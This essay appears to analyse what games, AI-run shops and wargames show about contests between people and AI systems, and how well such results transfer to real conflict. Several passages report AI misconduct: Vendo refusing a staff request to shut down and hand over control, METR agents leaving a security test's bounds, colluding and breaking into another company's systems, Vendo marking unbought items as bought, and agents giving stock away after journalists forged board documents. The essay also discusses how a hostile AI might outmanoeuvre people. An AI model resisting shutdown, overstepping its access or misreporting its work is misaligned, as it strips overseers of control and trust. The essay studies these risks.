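Visitors started 6,047 sessions, and only about 10% ended in a finished game. If people tended to quit when they were losing, the 88.4% win rate would be too high. To check this, the developer looked at the 2,900 sessions in which a person played at least one turn and then left. Nobody had been eliminated yet in 98.1% of these, and the person had already lost in only 20. The developer concluded that quitting did not distort the win rate.

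This reply deals with people who left after being knocked out, but not with people who left because they were about to be. A player can be far behind while all four are still in the game. The session counts make it possible to see how much this could matter:

| Treatment of unfinished games | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 88% |
| Add the 20 in which the person was already out, as losses | 86% |
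| Add everyone who quit after reaching turn 20, as losses | 48% |
| Add everyone who quit after at least one turn, as losses | 15% |

The third line assumes that all the finished games lasted at least 20 turns. This is very pessimistic, since some of those players were surely winning, but still leaves people well above 25%. The last line is hard to believe because most people left early, probably before they knew how they were doing. So people's advantage over these machines looks real, but its size is uncertain. The finished games also overrepresent people who understood the rules and liked the game enough to continue.

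Bugs in the game are harder to allow for. In *Which AI Lies Best?*, a January 2026 discussion on Hacker News, one player reported that the game stopped when it asked for a donation of chips. lout332 fixed this within hours. Other players described a chip that failed to capture a pile when it should have, and a model that could not move because it held only captured chips. Several said that the models referred to captures that hadn't happened or passed up obvious ones. One person won without discussing strategy with the models.

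Some of this may be bad play by weak models. But if the software gave the models a wrong or confusing picture of the board, the results partly measure the software. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* offers a way to separate the two. It estimates how often a model's games end early through timeouts or repeated invalid moves, and separately how often the model wins the games that end properly. Its data cover about 38,000 matches at 30 two-player games, with human players as well as 57 models. A similar split for So Long Sucker would show whether people won because the models chose poor strategies or because they failed to keep track of the game.

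The project also has no games in which a strong model takes the human player's place. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, could play three copies of Kimi K2 under the same rules as the 207 people who did so. If Gemini also won about 93% of the time, those 207 games would show that Kimi K2 is easy to beat at So Long Sucker, and would be little evidence of any special human skill at handling machines.

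## AI negotiators in real shops and supply contracts

Shop customers have far more freedom than the people who beat language models at So Long Sucker, who had to follow the rules of the game. Customers can haggle, come back next week with a different story, or make up a company policy, and if it works the shop loses real money. The fullest record of this comes from a shop that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened in its own office in 2025 and later lent to a newspaper.

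### A shop that gave discounts to nearly everybody

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop for about a month. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office chat system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves. Claudius could search the web and keep notes, and was instructed to make a profit.

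The customers knew they were dealing with Claude and immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but employees easily talked it into numerous discount codes. Others then cited those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

One employee questioned why Anthropic staff got a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. On an item that costs the shop $8 and sells for $10, such a discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss on almost every sale. Claudius called the employee's point excellent and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

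Haggling caused only part of the shop's losses. The steepest fall in its value came from metal cubes, which became popular after someone jokingly asked for one. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the loss came from customers' pressure and how much from mistakes that nobody had encouraged.

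### What the operators changed

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes what happened after the company and Andon Labs reworked the system. They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. They also made changes aimed at particular weaknesses:

| Weakness | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Prices below cost | The agent could always see what it had paid, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting | Higher, more realistic prices |
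| Special orders that customers might not pay for | Links for collecting payment before ordering | None given separately |
| Discounts and giveaways | A second agent, "Seymour Cash", acted as chief executive and approved financial decisions | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways |
| False claims by customers | No new defences | Staff kept fooling both agents |

Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to the compulsory price checks and little to the chief executive, Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. A full refund gives up as much revenue as four 25% discounts, so the fall in discounts overstates how much tougher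 the shop had become.

The customers' behaviour had also changed. Anthropic writes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Nobody can tell how many discounts the new system would have given to customers who were still pushing hard for them. Keeping one machine on the old set-up would have helped answer this.

The new tricks mostly involved facts and authority. One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to accept until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive, somebody claimed without evidence that an entire part of the organisation had voted the same way. Claudius believed it, then confused the name with the job and announced that an employee named Mihir was now the actual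 chief executive. The operators had to step in to put Cash in charge.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

In mid-November 2025, the shop moved to the *Wall Street Journal*, where journalists tested both versions in turn. Stern (2025) describes what happened from the journalists' side in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, which To Vima also published.

The old version, running on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. After one of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, Claudius declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another journalist accused it of breaking a company rule, which the journalist had made up, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several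 bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt. The headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, presumably because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

After a week, the operators switched to the new version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices and unusual stock. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story came back with forged company documents. According to these, the business existed partly to bring joy to the newsroom, and its board had suspended both Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash. After the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the decision, and everything was free again.

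The journalist changed tactics once a supervisor, Cash, made Claudius harder to persuade, and challenged Cash's right to give orders. Cash offered little protection because it had no independent way to check who was on the board, and it received news of the board from Claudius, the agent it was supposed to control.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested the new version might have failed because its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, had filled up with old conversations and instructions. Showing the same documents to a fresh copy would test this. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team responsible for the trial, also said the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. The result may exaggerate how easily people could fool the models customers use.

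The set-up also gave the journalists an advantage that few of the games gave human players. A journalist whose trick failed lost only time, and neither Anthropic nor Stern describes Claudius barring anyone for trying. If 70 people each try a trick with a 2% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%. One success was enough to make everything free for the whole newsroom, so a shopkeeper could handle almost every conversation well and still go bankrupt.

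### Who learned from the losses

Claudius learned little that lasted. It responded to demand, for example by starting a pre-order service after a customer suggested one. But within a week of deciding to abolish discounts, it was offering them again, even though it could keep notes.

Most of the lasting improvement came from staff at Anthropic and Andon Labs, who noticed what had gone wrong and then swapped the model, added a tool or rewrote the instructions. They did not train any model specifically to run a shop, and newer models did the job better because they were more capable in general. As with KataGo, the repairs fixed known weaknesses but left others. The operators took months to get from the first version to the one they sent to the newsroom, and one journalist found a way to exploit it in less than two weeks.

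Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune in June 2026 that after six months the machine in Anthropic's own office was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, also quotes him as doubting that humans could do much better. But around the six-month mark, a similar system was giving away its stock in the newsroom trial. Business in the office may have been quiet partly because the customers had lost interest in attacking the machine.

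About 25 Fortune editors and reporters put a later agent, Vendo, through a harder test. They asked it to buy supplies for a conference and immediately tried to make it fail. One used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and said a request had been officially approved, but Vendo rejected it. This is encouraging after what happened at the *Journal*, but the article describes only one forged letter. Vendo was also buying supplies for an event, so nobody spent several weeks trying to bargain down its prices.

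Vendo also refused a staff member's request to shut down and hand control to a human. An agent that ignores everybody who claims authority is safe from impostors, but its owners will have trouble correcting it. The shop needs a reliable way to tell owners from impostors, such as accepting rule changes only through a channel that customers can't use.

Vendo had more trouble with ordinary work than with the tricks. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders, marked items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

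### Losing money without being tricked

Andon Labs' larger businesses have also lost money, but apparently not because customers outwitted the agents running them. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles prices, suppliers, hiring and stock, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. The shop has no price tags, so customers have to ask what things cost, and The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found the prices steep.

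By September, the shop's original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found nobody else there on a sunny weekday afternoon and nothing useful for sale. Customers who don't like a shop's prices or stock can stay away. This hurts the shop as much as a customer successfully tricking it, but leaves no conversation to study.

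In Stockholm, an agent based on Google's Gemini opened a café in mid-April with about $21,000. Within a month it had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of goods, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). It had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some of the spending was for setup, so the early figures may make the business look worse than it was. A shop's total loss is also poor evidence of how easily people can exploit its AI.

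### Bargaining within fixed limits

Other companies give their negotiating systems much less freedom. On Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand market, individual sellers often lose a sale because they are away when a buyer writes or don't bargain well. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers for them. One component identifies the buyer's offer. A language model then chooses an action, such as making a counteroffer or holding firm, and the system randomly picks a style of persuasion, such as humour or a warning that the item may sell out. If the action needs a new price, a formula draws one from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the lowest price the seller will take. This should make it harder to talk the agent into giving things away, although the language model still decides when to accept an offer.

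The full system closed 69% of deals, compared with 55% for a basic version. Most of the gain came from tracking the buyer's offers, which alone raised the basic version's rate to 68%. When the only addition was asking the model to anticipate the buyer's next move, the rate rose to 61%.

The agent closed its deals near the bottom of the seller's range. Kong and colleagues measure the price as

(deal price − seller's lowest price) / (listed price − seller's lowest price).

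The paper describes a higher score as better for the buyer, but its formula implies the reverse. The basic version scored about 5% and the full system 15%. For a bicycle listed at 500 yuan by a seller who would accept 400, those scores mean prices of about 405 and 415 yuan, so buyers got most of the possible discount in both cases.

These figures come from GPT-4o's judgments of whether each conversation ended in a deal and at what price, not from sales records, and the paper doesn't state whether the buyers in this test were people. Thousands of Xianyu sellers tried the agent, but the paper doesn't compare their actual sales with those of sellers who didn't use it. Nor does it examine buyers who meet the agent repeatedly. The agent's habits are the same whichever seller it represents, so a regular buyer could learn them in one purchase and use them in the next, which the anonymous players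 in Cicero's league could not easily do. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025), a later study with Alibaba co-authors, introduces 3,014 test tasks to check whether agents keep track of what buyers want, but this is also a benchmark rather than a field result.

Walmart's supplier chatbot is older and has been used for contracts of real value. Walmart piloted it in Canada before ChatGPT's release, using software from Pactum, and Van Hoek and colleagues described the pilot in the Harvard Business Review in 2022. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), which summarises their article, reports that the three-month pilot covered small suppliers of goods and services such as shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved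 1.5% on average and got more time to pay. This summary gives the 64% as a share of the 100 suppliers invited, but ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* gives it as a share of those who took part. With 89 participants, the second reading would mean about 57 agreements instead of 64.

Walmart's buyers often hadn't negotiated these contracts before, because the sums were too small to be worth their time, so the savings don't show that the chatbot bargained better than a person. On a $20,000 contract, a 1.5% saving is $300, which is worth having only if the negotiation costs almost nothing.

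Later company figures were higher, with 68% of suppliers reaching a deal and average savings of 3%, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*. However, suppliers who expect to meet the chatbot again can easily raise their opening price. One that wants $1,000 and expects to concede 3% can open at $1,031. Walmart would then record a saving of $31 but pay what it would have paid anyway. To detect this, someone would have to compare prices over several years with those of similar suppliers who never dealt with the chatbot.

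MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that companies hoping to win new business often suspect that buyers use automated negotiations only to push down their existing suppliers' prices. A Thunderbird School of Global Management case study of pilots at Walmart and the shipping company Maersk also mentions difficulty in maintaining supplier relationships. A supplier who feels badly treated may bid less often or give better service to another customer, and the chatbot's success rate would not include either effect.

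A forged board decision would probably not work against such a system. Pactum advertises that its customers set the limits before negotiations begin and that anything outside them goes to a human. The language models also don't write new contract clauses, according to Human Progress' *Contract Negotiation Bots Could Soon Be on Both Sides of the Table*. Because that protection comes from restricting what the software can agree to, Walmart's results are weak evidence of how a language model with Claudius's freedom would do against professional suppliers.

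### When agents trade for both sides

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents did all the bargaining for 69 employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. Without checking back with them, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. One agent bought a snowboard identical to the one its user already had, which shows that a ten-minute interview may reveal little about how much someone values an item.

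Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Project Deal was therefore much better controlled than the shops, although all the participants were volunteers from one company and had little reason to exploit each other.

Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. In the real market, the average person sold about 2.7 items and bought as many, so at that rate having Haiku instead of Opus would cost them about $14, more than the $12 median price of an item. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

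The participants didn't seem to notice, and rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

Employees who didn't notice they were at a disadvantage had no reason to change anything, and those who asked for tougher bargaining gained little from it. Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who gave the same instruction did not pay significantly less. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, by contrast, instructions mattered more than the choice of model. The change most likely to have helped the employees was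 a switch from Haiku to Opus, but nobody told them which model they had until the survey was over.

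## What these games can show about real conflict

The journalist who got everything for free from the *Wall Street Journal*'s vending machine forged a board decision. Diplomacy and Avalon players can't do anything like that, because the rules fix what each player may do. This limits the games' external validity, meaning how far their results hold in other settings. Real conflict here means an AI system working towards something people don't want while they try to stop it. Games differ greatly from that situation, but they are among the few settings where researchers have watched people and machines try to defeat each other.

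### Two opposite conclusions from the same wins

Anyone trying to stop a hostile AI system would probably rely on ordinary social skills, such as noticing what it is up to, lying to it and refusing its proposals. Diplomacy players did all of this to Cicero, and copies of Cicero still won 20 of 24 games, with a tiny language model and messages that rarely persuaded anybody. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero has not mastered the game, which would require messages that match its actions, discussion of alliances as well as single moves, and skill at persuasion. But if Cicero could win without those skills, a dangerous system might not need them either, and one that had them would be harder to beat. Predicting what people will do, planning against several of them at once and coping with their lies all sound like general abilities, and they are part of what an AI system would need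 to be a dangerous opponent.

The opposite conclusion rests on how much the rules helped the machine. Cicero's planner had a full set of legal orders and an exact definition of winning, and its language model was trained on tens of thousands of earlier games. GRAIL, the Avalon agent, can clear a player by deduction only because it has the exact number of Evil players, and the deduction fails if there might be one more. In a real conflict, people can bring in somebody new, change what they are fighting over or refuse to take part. On this view, Cicero's wins show what a machine can do once its designers have described the whole contest to it, but they are weak evidence about contests that people can redefine partway through.

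The two arguments are compatible, because an ability can be necessary for dangerous opposition but far from sufficient. How much the game results should worry anyone depends on how the games differ from real conflict. Some of those differences make the results overstate the danger, while others make them understate it.

### Rules, scores and deadlines

Diplomacy allows only a few kinds of order, so Cicero's planner can compare the plausible ones, whereas nobody could list the options in most real conflicts. This makes Cicero look more capable than it would be elsewhere. The games may instead make off-the-shelf models look less capable. Some of them played badly because they lost track of chips or wrote support orders that didn't work, and a real conflict might involve mostly emails and documents, which suit them better. A general model can also read a new rule and try to follow it, whereas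 Meta would have had to rewrite Cicero's planner to handle one.

Agreed scoring rules mostly help the machine. Developers can train it on the score, and it can predict what people will do from what the rules reward, which is how Cicero guarded against false promises. People with unknown or changing goals are harder to predict. But the games also set a demanding standard, because Cicero had to outdo six other players. A real system whose only goal was to keep running unnoticed could succeed without defeating anyone.

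Time pressure probably made Cicero look better, too. Its opponents negotiated for only a few minutes each turn, so they had little time to compare its promises with its record. People in a dispute that lasts months can check claims and ask for advice. But in a cyberattack that takes seconds, they would have even less time than the Diplomacy players did, so the game results would understate how well a machine could do.

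Players earned small sums or nothing, so they had little reason to spend a week studying an opponent. People with a company or a country to protect would prepare harder, so in this respect the games make the models look stronger than they would be in a real conflict. But high stakes can also discourage people from fighting back. Students in Osaka almost stopped refusing GPT-5.4's offers when a refusal might cost another student money. A hospital that depends on an AI system to schedule operations would have a much stronger reason to put up with bad behaviour from it.

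### What people could do outside a game

Most of the human players were students, volunteers or hobbyists. A real opponent could call on specialists, so results against average players probably overestimate how well a machine would do against a prepared defence. When the machine can choose whom to approach, those results may be accurate or may even underestimate it. The newsroom journalists needed only one of their many attempts to succeed, and a machine that tries to trick thousands of people would have the same advantage.

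People in these studies also had little chance to learn. Many people in Cicero's league met it only once, and none could recognise it in the next game. In a long conflict, people would meet the same system repeatedly and share what they found. A bank that discovers how a fraud works can warn other banks, but a Diplomacy player who noticed that Cicero's silence often meant an attack had no way to tell Cicero's next opponents. Both differences would make the machine less successful in a long conflict than in these games. Sharing could also help the machine, since copies of a model can exchange information quickly, but the copies in these games began with no knowledge of earlier matches.

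No player could switch the machine off or change it, so the games leave out what may be people's greatest advantage. Anthropic's staff replaced the model running their shop and rewrote its instructions, and this achieved more than any customer did by arguing with it. The value of being able to intervene like this depends on somebody noticing the problem and having the authority to act. It also depends on where the system runs, because a company can shut down its own servers but can't recall copies of a model that strangers have downloaded.

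The machines also lacked options, so results from these games understate what a real system could do. Cicero could send messages and give orders to units, but it couldn't look up who its opponents were, read their conversations with each other, start a second copy of itself in another seat or leave a losing game. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case from July 2026 in which AI agents taking a security test went outside its bounds, worked together when they were supposed to be separate, and broke into another company's systems.

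Nobody has measured how large these biases are, so they can't be added up. The power to disconnect a system is probably the largest once people know they are in a conflict and agree on what to do. Until then, the machine's extra options may matter more. A game that announces the contest at the start skips that earlier period.

### How people learned to beat a superhuman Go program

Practice matters because a nearly perfect record can hide a serious weakness. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, who had learned the ring attack from their program, beat a KataGo bot even after giving it nine free stones at the start. With that lead, a human professional would beat practically anyone, human or machine. Other people have since used the attack against four more strong Go programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

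Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the developers' retraining of KataGo and two other repairs by training new attackers against each. One of the other repairs alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that the defender practised against a series of different attackers:

| Defender | Attacker's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's training as a share of the defender's |
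|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 | – |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 | Under 5% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |

For comparison, KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to play better than any human. The 91% came from a new trick that doesn't involve a ring. The attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and then a rule against repeating an earlier position stops KataGo from taking back what it lost. The third repair used a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that version too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

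The repairs did stop the old attacks almost completely, and deeper search made the new ones less reliable. The researchers' attackers could also practise against a frozen copy as often as they liked, an advantage that people facing a hostile system might lack.

Cicero's opponents had far less practice than these attackers and no program to search for its weaknesses, so it could have a similar flaw despite its 20 wins. Tseng and colleagues argue that it should be unusually easy to make a program robust in Go, because there are few legal moves and the program already plays so much better than people. If so, systems that have to handle free conversation probably have more weaknesses to find. But finding a weakness helps only if there is time to use it. A Go player can play again after losing, whereas the first encounter might decide a real conflict.

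### Wargames with experts and with models

Wargames are closer to real conflict in subject. Players typically act as political or military leaders in an invented crisis, and an umpire decides the results of their choices. Governments use wargames to study decisions they can't safely rehearse any other way.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate whole teams of experts in the same crisis. The game had two stages and 21 possible actions, such as holding fire unless fired upon or calling up reserves. Human teams and those simulated by GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These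 counts probably overstate the agreement, since a study of this size can miss real differences.

The models' teams also reached their decisions differently, with simulated members who made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Describing every member as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what a team chose. A planner who used such a model to stand in for a particular foreign leader would therefore learn little about that leader. These labels described the model's own team, so the result doesn't support Payne's reading of the study as showing that models can't take account of differences between opponents. When Lamparth and colleagues varied whether China wanted to escalate, both the experts and the models changed their choices.

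This is useful evidence about transfer, because it shows that a model can resemble people overall and still differ from them on about half of the individual decisions. It can't show who would win, because the experts and the models never played against each other. The second stage also began the same way whatever a team had done in the first, so no team could learn from the other side's response to its moves.

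In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, the two sides did respond to each other, but both were language models. Each turn, a model could see a record of earlier turns, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose one of 30 actions. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 70% of its middle-level actions went further than it had announced. According to Payne, its opponents failed to adjust even though they could see this pattern in the record. A real conflict would require this kind of adaptation, but without human players, the simulations can't show whether people would have done better.

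A deadline also seemed to change who won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In two of those wins, Gemini 3 Flash had just noted GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, and predicted that it would hold back again. With 12 games, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Payne also points out that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so something else in the scenario may have mattered. If a time limit can have an effect this large, a win rate under one set of conditions does not reliably predict the win rate under another.

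At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that concern for their reputations stopped them. A simpler explanation is that making a concession while the other side attacks loses territory. Each turn, territory shifts towards whichever side has escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. The game also replaces some nuclear-level choices with more extreme ones, to represent accidents. These replacements produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both counted as GPT-5.2's, although it had chosen less extreme actions. A post on LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the paper for including these accidents in its totals of the models' actions.

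A small experiment fits the idea that the rules matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states run by AI players. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out.

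Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute more of the models' escalation to their training data, since published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats much more than backing down. They also argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a war. Forecasting a conflict between AI systems and people would therefore also require evidence about how the people would behave.

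*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a November 2025 wargame in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russia played by an off-the-shelf model, which Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, Russia sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned some oil exports and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés split over whether to press on or hold back, and some said the speed of the model's replies kept them under pressure. Several of Russia's moves depended on lies or outside institutions, which suggests that off-the-shelf models can use a wider set of moves than Diplomacy allows.

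The machine was much worse at reacting. Participants noticed that it seemed to increase the pressure whatever NATO did. This was partly because its instructions gave each Russian institution a weight in the decision, and a NATO attack raised the defence ministry's weight by only 0.1, too little to change the pattern. Someone who recognised that pattern could have planned around it, but the attachés had little chance to try in five turns, and the game had no winner or score to show whether it worked.

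### How old the models are

The wargame model was out of date when the attachés met it, and delays like this are common in studies with people. Recruiting players and publishing results takes longer than releasing the next model. The table shows the age of the main models that people faced:

| Contest with people | Model | Model dates from | Approximate age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Cicero | 2022 | Over 4 years |
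| Werewolf, 160 players | GPT-3.5 | First months of ChatGPT | Nearly 4 years |
| Arctic wargame | "ChatGPT 4.0" | 2023 or 2024 | At least 2½ years |
| Mafia in a group chat | Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Nearly 2½ years |
| Newsroom shop, first version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 22 months |
| Avalon, comparison team | o4-mini | April 2025 | 20 months |
| So Long Sucker, half of machine seats | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 17 months |
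| Business-school negotiations | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 16 months |
| Newsroom shop, second version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 15 months |
| Three-stage bargaining in Osaka | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 9 months |
| None of the above | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | 2026 | The strongest public models |

An old failure that came from a lack of general ability may not predict how current models perform. GPT-5 hardly ever made the arithmetic mistakes that GPT-4.1 kept making in the business-school cases, although it came out only about four months later. If a model lost at So Long Sucker because it forgot who held which chips, its successor may not forget. The 88% human win rate in that game is therefore a poor estimate of how people would do against current models.

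Other failures came from the set-up, and a better model may not fix them. Claudius had no reliable way to check who sat on the company's board, and GPT-5.4 had no record of earlier rounds. A more capable model would still lack this information, though it might be more suspicious or ask for proof. Weaknesses can also persist as a program improves, as when the Go program KataGo got stronger but still lost to ring attacks.

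Old successes remain better evidence than old failures. If Cicero could beat informed hobbyists in 2024 with 2022 technology, then such a system is possible, and newer technology doesn't change that. Today's general models might still not match Cicero at Diplomacy, since nobody built them for it. Human opponents have changed too. Cicero's league ended a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, when few people had practice recognising machine writing. Players today might be quicker to suspect a machine, or so used to machine-written messages that they no longer notice them.

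### An experiment on adaptation

Testing whether people can learn to beat a current system would take informed experts, many matches against the same opponent and a way to share what they learn. The US military has planned a tournament with a few of these features. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that Marines and other service members were due to play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. They would also have a tool based on a language model for reviewing their games. If the same people play several times, and the organisers publish the results in the order they were played, the tournament could show whether reviewing past games helps people catch up with the AI.

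Full-press Diplomacy would suit a more direct test, because it includes talk, alliances and betrayal, and earlier results exist for comparison. In each game, a squad of six experts would play against one machine, knowing which country it controlled. The experts would be paid more for higher scores. After each game they would write down what they had noticed, and all the squads could read these notes. The developers would have to keep the same version of the model throughout, since an update partway through could hide the experts' learning or be mistaken for it.

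The main result would be the change in the machine's score from the first half of the games to the second. Diplomacy scores vary a lot, so this takes many games. Diplodocus's average had a standard error of 4 points over 50 games, which implies that single-game scores vary by about s = 28 points around the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of d = 10 points at the usual level of significance, each half needs about

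n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² ≈ 123 games.

Eight squads playing 30 games each would come close, with 120 games in each half. At the $70 a game that Wongkamjan and colleagues paid, paying the players would cost about $100,000. True experts would probably charge more. A careful study would also need more games, because games played by the same squad resemble one another.

A second set of eight squads would face the same model, but it would write notes about each player after every game and read them before the next. Comparing the two sets would show whether the model can adapt too, and whether this memory becomes a weakness. Players who knew about the notes could keep every promise for 20 games to earn a good reputation, then betray the model in the games with the largest prizes.

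If the machine's score falls, the experts might have learned its habits, become better at Diplomacy, or agreed to gang up on whoever sat in its seat. Each squad should therefore finish with some games against a different current model and some against a visiting human expert, both in the same announced seat. If the squad's advantage disappears against the new model, the squad had learned the old model's habits. If the squad beats the human visitor just as badly, the result mainly shows that six players can beat one.

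In the last few games, the players could also vote to change a rule, perhaps by adding a province or allowing any four players to suspend the machine for a turn if each gives up a supply centre. The machine would receive the change in writing when the other players do. A system like Cicero would need new programming before it could plan for the new rule. A general model could respond immediately, for example by offering one of the four a reason to vote against suspending it.
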